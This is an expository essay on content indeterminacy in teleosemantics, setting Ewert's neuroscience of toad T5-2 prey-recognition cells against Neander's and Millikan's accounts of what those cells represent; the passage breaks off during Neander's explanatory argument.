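# What a Toad's Prey-Recognition Cells Represent: Content Indeterminacy in Teleosemantics

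## The question of what a detector represents

Content indeterminacy is a problem in the philosophy of mind about what a simple perceptual state represents. When a toad sees a worm, certain cells in its midbrain fire and the toad snaps. The worm is a small, elongated moving object, but it is also food and an animal of a particular kind, and philosophers disagree about which of these the firing represents. The disagreement is most serious for teleosemantics, the family of theories on which what a state represents depends on what the underlying system did that led natural selection, learning or some similar process to preserve it. Karen Neander argued from the neuroscience of the toad that the cells represent a worm-like moving object. On Ruth Millikan's theory, the best-known rival, such cells represent food.

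The standard example is a frog rather than a toad. A frog snaps at almost anything small, dark and moving, and enough of those things are edible insects to keep it fed. Philosophers took the example from Jerome Lettvin and his colleagues, who recorded from the frog's visual system in the 1950s. In 1990 Jerry Fodor, a philosopher of mind and critic of teleosemantics, used it to pose a problem that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) sets out at length. Some state inside the frog comes between seeing and snapping. It might mean that there is a fly, that there is food, or only that there is a small, dark, moving thing. If someone flicks a lead pellet past the frog and the frog snaps it up, whether the snap rests on an error depends on what the state means.

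| If the state means that there is | a fly passes | a small edible beetle passes | a pellet passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fly | correct | mistaken | mistaken |
| food | correct | correct | mistaken |
| a small, dark, moving thing | correct | correct | correct |

The frog does the same thing in every cell of the table, so we can't tell which row is right by watching it snap. If the bottom row is right, the frog has had a bad meal but has not misrepresented the world. That row still allows for error, because the same state would be mistaken if something large and looming caused it.

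The rows differ in the content they give the state, that is, in what the state represents as being the case and so what would make it correct or mistaken. A state misrepresents when it occurs but its content does not hold. Most philosophers in this debate treat the capacity to misrepresent as a mark of real representation, and spots on the skin show why. If spots mean measles in the sense in which smoke means fire, then the spots on a patient without measles do not mean measles, so they are not false, whereas a belief that the patient has measles would be.

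It is tempting to pick the row on which the frog is wrong least often, on the thought that evolution would hardly build an animal to be wrong. Roche and Sober, in *Hypotheses that Attribute False Beliefs*, give a reason to resist. They compare two frogs. The safe frog sorts what it sees into "fly or pellet" and "neither", never errs, and eats every pellet. The risky frog tries to tell flies from pellets and sometimes fails. Let $s_1$ and $s_2$ be the chances that a fly or a pellet is present, $b$ the gain from eating a fly, $c$ the cost of eating a pellet, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the risky frog's chances of taking a fly for a pellet and a pellet for a fly. The risky frog does better exactly when

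$$c\,s_2(1-e_2) > b\,s_1 e_1,$$

that is, when what it saves on the pellets it spots exceeds what it loses on the flies it passes up. If pellets are five times as common as flies and one pellet costs forty times what a fly is worth, the risky frog wins even while misjudging half of each. The two frogs behave differently, so the result cannot choose among readings of a single frog. It does mean that frequent error is no objection to a reading by itself.

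### Why functions came into it

The simplest naturalistic theory of content, the crude causal theory, leaves no room for error. On this theory, a state represents that an F is present if and only if, whenever the state occurs, the presence of an F caused it. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Joan sees a small fox and comes to believe that there is a cat. Because the fox caused her belief, the theory implies that beliefs of that type mean "cat or small fox" rather than "cat", and so Joan is right. The same reasoning applies to any apparent mistake, since whatever caused it becomes part of the content. Fodor named this the disjunction problem, after the "or". More careful theories that explained content by correlation or information ran into related problems, and Godfrey-Smith (1989), in *Misinformation*, remarked that no other problem had troubled them so persistently.

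Biological functions seemed to offer a solution because a thing can have a function without performing it. A damaged pineal gland that secretes no melatonin still has the function of secreting melatonin, which is why a doctor can say that something is wrong with it. The relevant kind of function is a trait's selected function, the past effect for which natural selection, learning or a similar process kept traits of that type. Neander defines the function of a physiological part, roughly, as whatever parts of its type did that added to the fitness of the organism's ancestors and so caused the underlying genes to be selected. Many philosophers add that the selection must be fairly recent, since otherwise a penguin's flippers would still have the function of flight.

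Robert Cummins proposed a rival notion, on which a part's function is whatever it contributes to some larger activity of the system under study. This notion is useful in anatomy, but its critics complain that it gives no proper account of malfunction, since a gland that contributes nothing would seem to have no function to fail at. Teleosemantics needs such an account, so most of its defenders use selected functions.

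A selected trait can have effects that are not part of its function. Hearts pump blood and also thump, and every ancestral heart that pumped also thumped. But ancestral hearts helped their owners survive by pumping. A silent pump would have served just as well, while a thumping organ that moved no blood would have been useless. Philosophers of biology therefore say that there was selection *for* pumping and only selection *of* things that thump. The function is the effect that made the difference to survival, so two effects can always occur together even though only one is the function.

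Teleosemantics extends these norms from organs to representations. On the simplest version, a state has the content that an F is present if the system that produces it has the function of producing it when an F is present. Producing it when no F is present is a failure of the same general sort as the gland's, so the theory allows for misrepresentation without assuming any prior facts about meaning. These norms are descriptive. To say that the frog's visual system is supposed to respond to something is to report on the history of frogs, not to claim that the frog has an obligation. Teleosemanticists differ over whether to emphasize the part of the system that produces the state or the consumer, the part that uses it, and this choice will matter a great deal.

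Teleosemantics was supposed to derive the content of the frog's detector from its function. Fodor objected that the function is no easier to determine than the content.

### Which link in the chain, and which property

Two questions get confused here. One is the distality problem, which concerns where in the causal chain the represented thing lies. Garson, in *Do Constancy Mechanisms Save Distal Content?*, illustrates it with a cow. The cow reflects light, which makes a cow-shaped impression on the retina, which leads to a state in the brain. Why does that state mean that there is a cow, rather than that there is a cow-shaped impression on the retina? A system that evolved to respond to the animal did so by responding to the impression, so it seems to have both functions. Even if very simple systems represent neither, the problem also arises for people. Someone who sees a chair across the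 room and goes to sit on it is evidently representing a solid object, not a pattern of activity in their own eye.

The other question is property indeterminacy. Here everyone agrees that the state is about the object out in the world, but they disagree about what the state represents the object as being. In Garson's example, the firing of the toad's cells is about the worm, and the question is whether it represents the worm as a worm, as an edible snack, or as a small elongated object moving along its own length.

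Philosophers often call these the "horizontal" and "vertical" problems, but they don't all mean the same thing by "vertical". Artiga, in *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, uses "horizontal" for the choice among links in the causal chain and "vertical" for the choice among properties, and says he is following Godfrey-Smith. Garson does the same. Roche and Sober also call the causal chain horizontal, and they report that Neander does too, with a reference to Kim Sterelny's work of 1990. But they order their vertical candidates by logical strength, from "fly or pellet" through "fly" to something more specific. Artiga's vertical candidates, such as being nutritious and being small, need not entail one another. Another writer could also swap the two labels, since neither word describes its problem. "Distality problem" and "property indeterminacy" are much harder to misread.

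Some cases are hard to classify under either name. Peter Schulte imagines insects that turn red when they eat potassium, and toads that have evolved to snap at the red ones because toads need potassium. The toad's state could be about redness or about potassium. Schulte treats this as an extreme version of the distality problem, presumably because the potassium comes before the colour in the causal chain. Garson replies that the red thing and the thing containing potassium are the same insect, so the question is which of its properties the state represents. Garson seems to have the better argument, but the example does show that one property of an object can come before another in the causal chain, much as a cow comes before its image.

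### Properties that go together and properties that work together

Property indeterminacy comes in two forms, which need different treatment. Fodor's form concerns properties that always occur together. He supposed, unrealistically and for the sake of argument, that in the frog's natural surroundings all flies are small, dark, moving things and all small, dark, moving things are flies. Snapping at flies would then have benefited ancestral frogs exactly as much as snapping at small, dark, moving things, because these were the same snaps. One can therefore describe the detector's function either way, and if content depends on which description somebody chooses, nobody has explained it in terms of natural facts.

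The pellets are a slight distraction from this problem. Fodor sometimes asked why the state does not mean "fly or pellet", given that no pellets flew past ancestral frogs to spoil the correlation. Artiga, following Sterelny, answers that one could equally ask about "fly or flying pig". Ruling out such gerrymandered properties is a puzzle for everybody, including scientists, so it is unfair to hold it against teleosemantics in particular. But "food" and "small, dark, moving thing" are ordinary properties, so this answer does not rule out either one.

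Fodor's assumption is also stronger than his conclusion needs. In *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy*, Martínez imagines a creature, Democritus, whose brain contains a mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is near and makes him eat it. Most orange, round things where he lives are peaches, which are good for him. For Martínez, the mechanism has the function of indicating Fs if it has been more likely to be on when an F was nearby, if indicating Fs added to the fitness of Democritus's ancestors, and if this helps explain why Democritus has the mechanism now. The fitness added is the value of each kind of outcome (hit, miss, false alarm, correct rejection) multiplied by how often it happens, summed over all four.

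As an invented example, suppose that 100 of 1,000 moments in an ancestor's life offer something orange and round, and that 90 of those things are peaches. Eating a peach adds 10 units of fitness, eating any other orange, round thing reduces it by 2, and the remaining moments have no effect. If the mechanism is described as a peach detector, it has 90 hits, which add 900 units, and 10 false alarms, which subtract 20, for a total of 880. If it is described as a detector of orange, round things, all 100 are hits, and the total is still 880. The totals must match because both descriptions cover the same meals and differ only in whether ten of them count as errors or successes. A theory based only on total benefit therefore gives no basis for choosing between the descriptions, even when some orange, round things are not peaches.

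Artiga thinks that the distinction between selection for and selection of cannot settle what a detector represents, although it does rule out thumping as the heart's function. The second form of property indeterminacy, which Neander raised in 1995 with an example about antelopes, shows why one might agree. Suppose that an altered form of haemoglobin spreads through a population of antelopes. It increases oxygen uptake, which lets them reach richer summer pasture on higher ground, so they eat better, resist disease, outrun predators, attract mates and leave more young. Unlike the heart's thump, each of these effects helped the trait to spread. There was therefore selection for all of them, and the distinction does not single out one as the haemoglobin's function.

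As with the pellet, the choice of function affects what counts as failure. If one of these antelopes lives in a lowland paddock, its haemoglobin takes up oxygen as well as ever but does not get the animal to high pasture. The haemoglobin is then performing its function perfectly if that function is oxygen uptake, but not at all if it is access to pasture.

The frog's detector has a history with the same structure. It responded to small, dark, moving things, which helped the frog catch them and get the nutrients it needed to survive and breed. The prey's appearance triggered the detector, and its food value helped the frog survive and breed. Both can be true even if the correlations involved are imperfect, so pointing out that real ponds contain specks of mud does not help settle which property the detector represents. Asking which property was causally relevant does not obviously help either,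 since both were, at different stages.

Bergman (2021), in *Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?*, describes Neander's ordering of the candidate contents. The frog tracks small, dark, moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to get food. The lowest candidate is the triggering property, to which the detector is causally sensitive, and the highest is the benefit property, which makes responding worthwhile. Bergman credits Martínez with noticing that each end has an advantage. A low content makes the state as likely as possible to be true when it occurs, while a high content makes a true state as useful as possible to the frog. The idea that content follows function gives no reason by itself to prefer either.

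It is also not enough for a theory to assign each state a single content. Neander pointed out that a theory on which every mental state means "Today is Tuesday" would be free of indeterminacy. Artiga therefore requires a theory to assign one content per state, at least in most cases, and requires that content to be not too far from what science and common sense would attribute. The second requirement is hard to apply to a frog, because people have no very firm common-sense opinions about a frog's states. We therefore have to rely on the science, starting with what the cells of a real animal respond to when prey goes by.

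## How a toad tells prey from other moving objects

Biologists first looked for prey-detecting cells in the frog's optic nerve, the bundle of fibres that runs from the eye to the brain. In *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*, Lettvin, Maturana and colleagues (1959) recorded from single fibres of this nerve. Earlier researchers had mostly tested the fibres with spots of light, but Lettvin's team suspected that this was misleading, because a fibre might respond to shapes and movements that a spot of light does not have. They therefore placed the frog's eye at the centre of a grey metal hemisphere and used a magnet on the outside to move small shapes over the inner surface.

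Most of the fibres fell into four types. The first fired when a sharp edge came into view, whether or not it kept moving. The second fired only while an edge moved, and the third fired when the light dimmed. The fourth, which the team called net convexity detectors, responded to small dark objects.

Researchers in this field usually measure size in degrees of visual angle, which is how much of the view an object takes up. A card one centimetre wide, seen from seven centimetres away, covers about eight degrees. Each fibre is sensitive to one patch of the view, called its receptive field. A convexity detector fired when an object of three degrees or less moved through its receptive field, and fired most when the object was about half as wide as the field. It responded strongly to a large dark square that entered corner first, but not to one that entered edge first. Objects lighter than the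 background had almost no effect unless they stood out far enough from it to cast a shadow.

In one demonstration the team waved a colour photograph of grass and flowers in front of the frog, and the fibre did not fire. It fired strongly when they moved a fly-sized object across the photograph, but not when they fixed the object to the photograph and moved both together.

Lettvin and colleagues named each type of fibre after the quality of the stimulus that excited it most, which for these fibres is the curved edge of a dark object. They wrote that they had been tempted to use a bolder name, "bug perceivers", and asked, "Could one better describe a system for detecting an accessible bug?" The name was attractive because it suits the way frogs feed, which depends so heavily on movement that a frog will starve among motionless food.

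Otto-Joachim Grüsser and Ursula Grüsser-Cornehls later tested the idea of a "bug detector" in the eye. They measured the responses of the retinal ganglion cells, whose fibres make up the optic nerve, and concluded that no class of these cells was a detector of flies or beetles. According to Ewert's *Neurophysiological bases of visually released prey-catching and predator avoidance behaviors in toads*, they then recorded from the optic tectum, the part of the midbrain where most of the fibres end, and found no cells there that seemed suited to recognising prey either. They proposed that a frog does not recognise what it sees before it reacts.

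### Cardboard prey

Jörg-Peter Ewert, a neurobiologist at the University of Kassel, had more success with the common toad, *Bufo bufo*. In *The Neural Basis of Visually Guided Behavior*, Ewert (1974) explains that he chose toads because they respond to what they see in only a few, reliable ways, whereas the motivation of European frogs changes from moment to moment. Toads also learn slowly enough that an experimenter can repeat a test many times before experience alters the result.

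In the basic experiment, a toad sits in a glass cylinder while a piece of black cardboard circles it at constant speed, seven centimetres away, against a white background. If the toad treats the cardboard as prey, it turns repeatedly to keep the cardboard in the centre of its view. The experimenter counts the turns per minute.

To catch prey, a toad turns towards it, follows it, fixes it with both eyes, snaps, gulps and then wipes its mouth. In *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo*, Ewert, Borchers and v. Wietersheim (1978) argue that the toad must have sorted prey from other things before the first turn, because it seldom turns towards an object that lacks the features of prey. Ewert adds that an object's shape affects turning and snapping in the same way. Both points count against the proposal that the toad can recognise prey only after it has acted.

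Ewert varied the size and proportions of the cardboard. Below, "length" means how far a shape extends along its path, and "height" means how far it extends across its path.

| Black shape circling the toad | The toad's response |
|---|---|
| Square, 2° on a side | Just strong enough a stimulus to make it turn |
| Square, 4° to 8° on a side (5 to 10 mm) | Turns towards it more than towards other squares |
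| Square, more than 30° on a side | Turns away |
| 2° square made longer | Turns towards it more often as length increases, up to a limit |
| 2° square made taller | Turns towards it less often as height increases |

The last two rows are the important ones. Ewert and colleagues measured them by starting with a square of 2.5 millimetres and stretching it in one direction to two, four, eight and ten times that size. They tested twenty toads, and the cardboard moved at 20 degrees per second, which is one full circle every 18 seconds. A strip of 2.5 by 25 millimetres is attractive if it moves in the direction of its long axis, as a worm does. The same strip is not attractive if it moves sideways. The laboratory called these two presentations "worm" and "antiworm", and measured the difference between them as

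$$D = \frac{R_W - R_A}{R_W + R_A},$$

where $R_W$ and $R_A$ are the average responses to the worm-like and the sideways strip. If toads turned 30 times a minute towards one and 10 times towards the other, to take invented numbers, $D$ would be 0.5. It would be 1 if they turned only towards the worm-like strip, and 0 if they made no distinction.

A toad's response depends on the relation between the strip's shape and its direction of travel. A horizontal strip is worm-like when it moves horizontally but becomes an antiworm when it moves straight up, and toads treat it accordingly. Ewert found that toads also treat a row of separate small squares moving along the same path as prey. Adding an upright piece to the row to form an L weakens this response. When a second upright piece is added to form a shallow U, toads treat the whole as an enemy.

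Within limits, toads respond to the real size of the cardboard rather than its visual angle. A card that moves further away takes up less of the toad's view, but the toad still treats it as the same size. This matters for a predator that has to judge whether something will fit in its mouth, and it later made it harder for early studies to match the toad's behaviour with the firing of its cells.

Toads usually neither approach nor avoid stationary objects. The number of turns rises with the speed of the object and is highest at 20 to 30 degrees per second. The movement can be continuous or in steps.

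The prey does not have to be dark. Ewert reports that white objects on a black background normally attract toads more than black objects on a white one, although black on white is better at making them flee. The preference changes with the seasons. White on black attracts toads much more in summer, and black on white does in autumn and winter, when toads catch less prey in any case. Some ganglion cells in the retina change their preference at the same time. Ewert speculated that the change makes real prey harder to see, and so helps stop toads hunting as hibernation approaches.

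Ewert found that toads still prefer a worm-like strip to an antiworm when the contrast is reversed and the strip is white, but they distinguish the two less sharply. They also aim at the leading end of a black strip, where a real worm would have its head. When the strip is white, they aim at the trailing end and usually snap behind it and miss. He proposes that the toad aims where the view goes from light to dark, which is the front of a moving black strip and the back of a moving white one. Darkening therefore seems to guide the snap even when the object is white. But the phrase "small, dark, moving thing", which philosophers use for the frog, fits Lettvin's convexity detectors better than Ewert's toads. A better description of the toad's preferred stimulus would mention contrast, not darkness.

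Once the toad has fixed on its target, it completes the rest of the sequence even if the target disappears. If the experimenter removes the cardboard at that moment, the toad still snaps at the empty space, gulps and wipes its mouth.

### From the retina to the T5-2 cells

The toad's nervous system must distinguish worms from antiworms somewhere between the eye and the muscles. To find where, Ewert and his colleagues moved the same shapes through the receptive fields of single cells and compared each cell's firing with the toad's turning.

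The toad's retina has three classes of ganglion cell, called R2, R3 and R4. Each cell has a round receptive field with an excitatory centre and an inhibitory surround. As a square in the field grows, it covers more of the centre and the cell fires faster. Once the square extends into the surround, the firing slows. The classes differ mainly in the width of the centre, so each responds best to a different size of square.

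The toad's retinal ganglion cells respond to an object's height but hardly at all to its length. A narrow upright bar and a square of the same height make a ganglion cell fire at almost the same rate, although the square attracts the toad and the bar does not. Ewert concluded that the retina has no separate detectors for worms and enemies. How toads respond to speed and contrast seems to depend on the retina, but they must distinguish prey from other things later in visual processing.

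Most of the fibres from the retina end in the optic tectum, on the opposite side of the brain from the eye. Others end in the thalamus and the neighbouring pretectum, which together form the thalamic region. Three types of cell in these areas complete the circuit. TH3 cells, in the thalamic region, fire most when a moving object extends across its path, while T5-1 cells, in the tectum, fire most when it extends along its path. T5-2 cells, also in the tectum, respond most to worm-like objects and less as the object's height increases.

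| Cell type | Location | Receptive field | Effect of the object's shape on firing |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | Retina | About 4° | Rises with height to about 4°, then falls |
| R3 | Retina | About 8° | Rises with height to about 8°, then falls |
| R4 | Retina | 12° to 15° | Rises with height to 12° to 15°, then falls |
| TH3 | Thalamic region | About 46° | Highest for objects that extend across their path |
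| T5-1 | Optic tectum | About 27° | Rises mainly with length |
| T5-2 | Optic tectum | About 27° | Rises with length and falls with height |

The figures for the retinal cells are the widths of the excitatory centres.

In Ewert's proposed model, T5-1 cells excite a T5-2 cell and TH3 cells inhibit it, so it fires only when the excitation exceeds the inhibition. As an invented example, if a strip moving lengthwise produced 20 units of excitation and 4 of inhibition, the T5-2 cell would fire. If the same strip moving sideways produced 8 units of excitation and 12 of inhibition, the cell would not fire. The cell can therefore distinguish the two kinds of movement even though neither input is sufficient alone.

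A cell with a round receptive field can detect how a strip is oriented relative to its direction of movement. Ewert explains that this is possible because the stimulus is spread differently over space and time depending on that orientation. A strip that moves lengthwise passes over a narrow track for a long time, while a strip that moves sideways sweeps quickly over a broad one. This is true whichever way the strip is heading, so a single type of cell can deal with every direction. The monkey visual cortex does a similar job with cells that have elongated receptive fields, and it needs a great many of them to cover all orientations.

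Ewert and colleagues then compared the six types of cell. They recorded from 10 cells of each retinal class, 21 TH3 cells, 20 T5-1 cells and 18 T5-2 cells, and plotted average firing against the length or height of the strip. For each type, they calculated a coefficient for how closely the shape of its curve matched the corresponding curve for the toad's turning, with 1 being a perfect match. The coefficient for T5-2 cells was 0.9 for both increasing length and increasing height. R2 cells came closest to them, with 0.9 for length and 0.8 for height. No other type had a coefficient above 0.5 for increasing height.

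R2's high scores suggest that Lettvin was partly right, and Ewert and colleagues say that the evaluation of shape begins in the retina. But this kind of correlation doesn't reflect how steep a curve is. Length makes very little difference to the firing of a retinal cell, yet R2 can score 0.9 for length because its small changes go in the right direction. The measure $D$ takes account of the size of the difference, and T5-2 cells matched the toad's behaviour best on that measure too.

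The comparison had other weaknesses. It used only five sizes of strip in each direction. It also set the behaviour of active toads against recordings from paralysed ones, for which the strip was further away and moved at 7.6 degrees per second instead of 20. The team reported that the relation between shape and response stayed much the same at speeds from 5 to 20 degrees per second, but they had no such answer about size. The firing of T5-2 cells in paralysed toads depended on visual angle, whereas the turning of active toads depends on real size, and in 1978 nobody could say how the brain got from visual angle to real size.

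Grüsser and Grüsser-Cornehls criticised Ewert's case in a 1976 review. They wrote that his behavioural curves peaked at a height of eight degrees, and that his argument rested on a match between those curves and the firing of both types of tectal cell. Ewert and colleagues replied that there was no such peak, since turning declined as height increased, and that they had never claimed a match for T5-1. The published curves support them on this point. Ewert attributes his success in finding prey-selective cells partly to his choice of animal, because the preference for worm-like movement is strongest in the common toad and weakest in water frogs.

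### Electrodes and lesions

Because a match between two curves does not show that the cells cause the behaviour, Ewert's group passed small electric currents into the brains of toads that were free to move. The surface of the tectum maps the visual field, and when they stimulated a point on this map, the toad turned towards the corresponding place around it, although nothing was there. Stimulating the tectum could also produce snapping and mouth-cleaning. Currents in the thalamic region instead made toads shut their eyes, duck, turn away or leap away as if in panic.

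Ewert also tested the connections between the two regions. Currents in the thalamic region reduced the response of T5-2 cells to moving objects, as expected if thalamic cells inhibit T5-2 cells. Currents in the tectum excited thalamic cells, so each region affects the other.

In lesion experiments, toads without a tectum no longer turned towards prey or fled from enemies. Toads without the thalamic region lost only the avoidance, and turned towards anything that moved, including large objects that a normal toad would turn away from. When Ewert removed this region on one side of the brain, toads stopped distinguishing prey from other moving objects throughout the opposite half of the visual field, and smaller lesions affected smaller parts of it. Like the toads' behaviour, the T5-2 cells became less selective after these lesions, and they responded strongly to upright bars.

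The model predicts this. In the invented example, removing the inhibition leaves 20 units of excitation for the worm-like strip and 8 for the sideways one, and both may now be enough to set off a turn. However, simple subtraction does not explain why T5-2 cells fire in much stronger bursts after a lesion. Ewert thinks that excitation would grow as it spread through the tectum if the thalamic region did not hold it back. The thalamic input therefore seems to restrain the whole tectum as well as giving T5-2 cells information about height.

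Neither electrical stimulation nor thalamic lesions isolate the T5-2 cells, because an electrode excites whatever lies near its tip and a lesion affects other tectal cells too. The experiments show that the tectum can start prey-catching and that the thalamic region makes it selective. To connect prey-catching with T5-2 cells in particular, Ewert's group needed to record from those cells while a toad hunted.

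### Recordings from toads on the hunt

Ewert's group later recorded from T5-2 cells while toads responded to moving strips. When a worm-like strip entered the receptive field of a cell at the side of a toad's view, the cell fired faster and faster, and the toad began to turn just after the firing peaked. A T5-2 cell with its receptive field in front of the toad fired briskly before the snap and stopped as soon as the snap began. When the same strip was turned crosswise to its direction of movement, as an antiworm, the cell fired only once or twice and the toad stayed motionless.

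When the toad was inattentive and ignored the worm-like strip, the T5-2 cell responded only weakly, though still more to the worm than to the antiworm. So the cell's firing depends on the state of the toad as well as on the object.

In another test, the group lesioned the thalamic region with a second electrode while still recording from the same T5-2 cell. The antiworm, which had hardly affected the cell before, now produced a powerful burst, and the toad turned towards it. This is better evidence than a comparison between groups of animals, because the cell and the behaviour changed together in a single toad.

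The new recordings also resolved the mismatch between how tectal cells and toads respond to size, which had arisen because the earlier recordings used paralysed toads. In toads that could move, tectal cells responded to an object's real size, as the toads themselves do, while retinal cells still responded to its visual angle.

Ewert argues from these results that information about an object's features converges on particular cells, and he rejects the view that recognition is spread over the activity of very large numbers of them. His evidence is that some cells respond best to prey-like stimuli, and that their firing correlates with prey-catching, varies with the toad's attention, and loses its selectivity when prey-catching does. Stimulating the part of the tectum that contains these cells also triggers prey-catching. Tracing studies also show that T5-2 cells send fibres towards the groups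 of nerve cells that control the jaw and tongue.

Even Ewert does not think that a T5-2 cell triggers prey-catching alone. In *Neuroethology of releasing mechanisms* (1987), he proposed that different combinations of tectal cells trigger the turn, the approach and the snap. Some cells in each combination respond to the features of prey and others to its position. A single T5-2 cell has a receptive field of about 25 degrees, which is too wide to locate prey precisely, but a group of cells with overlapping fields could do so. Ewert later wrote that a single prey-selective cell is probably not enough to trigger prey-catching, and described these cells as significant components of a system. The later recordings confirmed that T5-2 cells are selective and are active at the right moment, but made it less plausible that they are the toad's only trigger.

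Ewert and his co-workers produced nearly all of this evidence and also devised the tests it passes. The lesion results are the hardest to explain away, because the lesions changed the cells and the behaviour together.

### What learning changes

Toads do not have to learn to prefer worm-like objects. Tadpoles are vegetarian and do not show this preference, but young toads have it as soon as they have changed into their adult form, before they have caught any prey. The preference becomes sharper as they grow.

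Experience can change a toad's preference for prey-shaped objects. In hand-feeding experiments, a toad that repeatedly sees its prey together with the experimenter's hand loses this preference and begins to treat large moving objects, including the hand, as prey. When Ewert's group disabled part of the forebrain called the posterior ventromedial pallium, the original preference returned. Ewert hypothesizes that the pallium reduces the thalamic region's inhibition of the tectum. If so, learning weakens the same input that the thalamic lesions removed and leaves the innate circuit in place.

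Toads can also learn to ignore a worm-like object if an experimenter shows it to them repeatedly. A second object of the same size but with different markings can immediately bring back the full response. With some pairs this works in only one order, so that B revives the response after A but A does not revive it after B. Toads can therefore tell apart objects that have the same length, height and direction of travel, which means that the well-known T5-2 curves describe an important part of what toads can see, but not all of it.

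Ewert and colleagues described T5-2 cells as selective but not specific, because they prefer worm-like objects but also respond to others. For this reason, Ewert later rejected the name "worm detector". He prefers "prey detector" because he takes the firing to measure the probability that an object belongs to the category of prey. This category includes beetles, woodlice and millipedes as well as worms, since all of them are narrow and move along their long axis. He bases the category's boundaries on how toads behaved in the cardboard experiments, and these boundaries shift with a toad's motivation and what it has learned.

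## Neander's argument that the toad represents a worm-like moving object

Karen Neander defended much the same answer for more than twenty years, though her wording and reasons changed. In "Misrepresenting and Malfunctioning" (1995), she held that the frog's detector represents a small, dark, moving thing. When a trait has spread because of a chain of effects, Neander took the first effect to be the trait's own function. In the article's antelope example, the altered haemoglobin takes up oxygen, but the antelope also needs legs to reach the high pasture and a gut to benefit from it. Similarly, the frog's detector responds to small, dark, moving things, and other parts of the frog turn this response into a meal.

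In "Content for Cognitive Science" (2006), Neander kept the same content but argued for it by asking which content scientists need to explain vision. In *A Mark of the Mental* (2017), she examined Ewert's work on the toad in detail and gave a causal definition of content. She now held that T5-2 firing represents a worm-like configuration of visible features at a particular location, meaning that a small, elongated object is there and is moving parallel to its longest axis.

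Egan, in *The Elusive Role of Normal-Proper Function in Cognitive Science*, considers the two descriptions close enough for the book to vindicate the earlier papers. They do agree that the state represents how the prey looks and moves, and not its value as food. But they disagree about some of Ewert's cardboard strips. Suppose that a toad's T5-2 cells fire at each of these:

| What the cells fire at | If they represent a small, dark, moving thing | If they represent a worm-like moving object |
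|---|---|---|
| Black strip moving lengthwise | correct | correct |
| Black strip moving sideways | correct | mistaken |
| White strip moving lengthwise | mistaken | correct |

Ewert's results favour the right-hand column. Toads prefer strips that move lengthwise whether the strips are black or white, and the T5-2 cells of an intact toad hardly respond to a black strip moving sideways. If the older description were right, these cells would fail to respond to many of the things they are supposed to detect.

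Each T5-2 cell responds to objects in its own part of the toad's view, so its firing concerns where something is as well as what it is like. As Egan recounts, Neander used this point against Fred Dretske's 1988 suggestion that a state represents whatever is most probable given that the state has occurred. Suppose, for illustration, that when a cell fires, there is a 90% chance of a worm-like object in its part of the view and a 95% chance of one somewhere in front of the toad. The larger area includes the smaller one, so the object is never less likely to be in the larger area. Dretske's rule would therefore favour a vague location, although toads can aim much more precisely.

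### Content as a response function

In Neander's terminology, a system responds to something when that thing causes it to do something. A response function is the selected function of producing a certain state in response to a certain thing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a visual system that goes into a state called RED when something red is in view. If natural selection favoured earlier visual systems partly because red things caused them to go into this state, the system has the function of responding to red by producing RED.

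This leads to Neander's basic definition of content, on which a perceptual state represents that C is present if the system that produces the state has the function of producing it in response to C. Neander offers this definition only for sensory and perceptual states. It would not work for thoughts about tomorrow, because tomorrow does not cause those thoughts.

As it stands, the definition does not solve the distality problem. Neander accepted that when natural selection favours a system for doing one thing by means of another, it favours the system for doing both. T5-2 firing would therefore represent the worm-like object, the light and the retinal pattern all at once.

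To prevent this, she added a clause for cases in which a system has the function of responding to two links in the same causal chain with the same state. If the system responded to the more distant link by responding to the nearer one, and not the other way round, the state represents the more distant link and not the nearer one.

Toads responded to objects by responding to patterns of light, and never the reverse, so the clause selects the object. The philosophers Carolyn Price and Marc Artiga have questioned whether the clause is consistent with the basic definition it supplements. The clause also causes trouble in a case that doesn't involve light, discussed below.

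### The causal argument

Neander's main argument against the claim that T5-2 firing represents food uses only the basic definition:

1. A perceptual state represents only what the system that produces it has the function of responding to with that state.
2. A system has the function of responding to a property only if natural selection favoured earlier systems of its type for responding to that property.
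3. Natural selection cannot favour systems for a sensitivity that they did not have.
4. The visual systems of ancestral toads were sensitive to worm-like configurations of features but not to nutritional value.
5. Therefore, the toad's visual system does not have the function of responding to nutritional value, and T5-2 firing does not represent food.

Premise 4 may look false. Worms are nutritious, and worms certainly made the cells of ancestral toads fire. But the premise concerns which property of the worm did the causing, and Neander had a test for this, which Balthazar, in *Distal Content in Informational Teleosemantics*, sets out. She borrowed it from David Lewis's theory of causation, which relies on what would have happened if things had been different. On this test, an event $c$ causes an event $e$ because $c$ has property D, rather than because it has property Q, if and only if

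- $c$ causes $e$,
- $e$ would still have occurred if $c$ had had D but not Q, and
- $e$ would not have occurred if $c$ had had Q but not D.

A toad's prey-recognition cells fire when a strip of black cardboard moves past lengthwise, because the strip resembles a moving worm even though it has no nutritional value. A dead worm lying still is nutritious, but toads usually ignore stationary objects. So a passing worm makes the cells fire because it is worm-like and moving, and its nutritional value makes no difference to the firing.

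The test also lets Neander answer Fodor, who supposed that the flies and the small, dark, moving things in the frog's environment were always the same objects. Even if two properties have always occurred together, we can ask how the detector would have responded to an object with only one of them. A perfect correlation therefore does not leave the content indeterminate.

Food value still belongs in the explanation of why toads have T5-2 cells. Balthazar mentions Dretske's distinction between triggering and structuring causes. When a driver starts a car, turning the key is the triggering cause. The way the manufacturer designed and assembled the car is a structuring cause, because it explains why turning the key has that effect. The food value of worms helped to structure the toad's visual system over many generations, but the worm's shape and movement trigger the cells, and Neander's definition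 makes content depend on the trigger.

Premise 4 is about ancestral toads, whereas Ewert tested living ones, but this gap is small. A visual system sensitive to food value in particular would need some way to detect it other than by how the object looks, and there is no reason to think that toads once had such an ability and lost it. Premise 3 is close to a truism. Premise 1 is the most doubtful, because someone who thinks that content depends on how the toad uses the firing has no reason to accept it.

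### The explanatory argument

Neander's other argument does not mention natural selection at all:

1. A theory of perceptual content should assign the contents that best serve the sciences that explain what animals can perceive.
2. These sciences are mainly concerned with visual processing, which in the toad means how T5-2 cells come to fire.
3. An explanation of how T5-2 cells come to fire has to mention the visible features to which they respond, and the word "food" does not identify those features.
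4. Therefore, a theory of perceptual content should say that T5-2 firing represents a worm-like configuration of features, not food.

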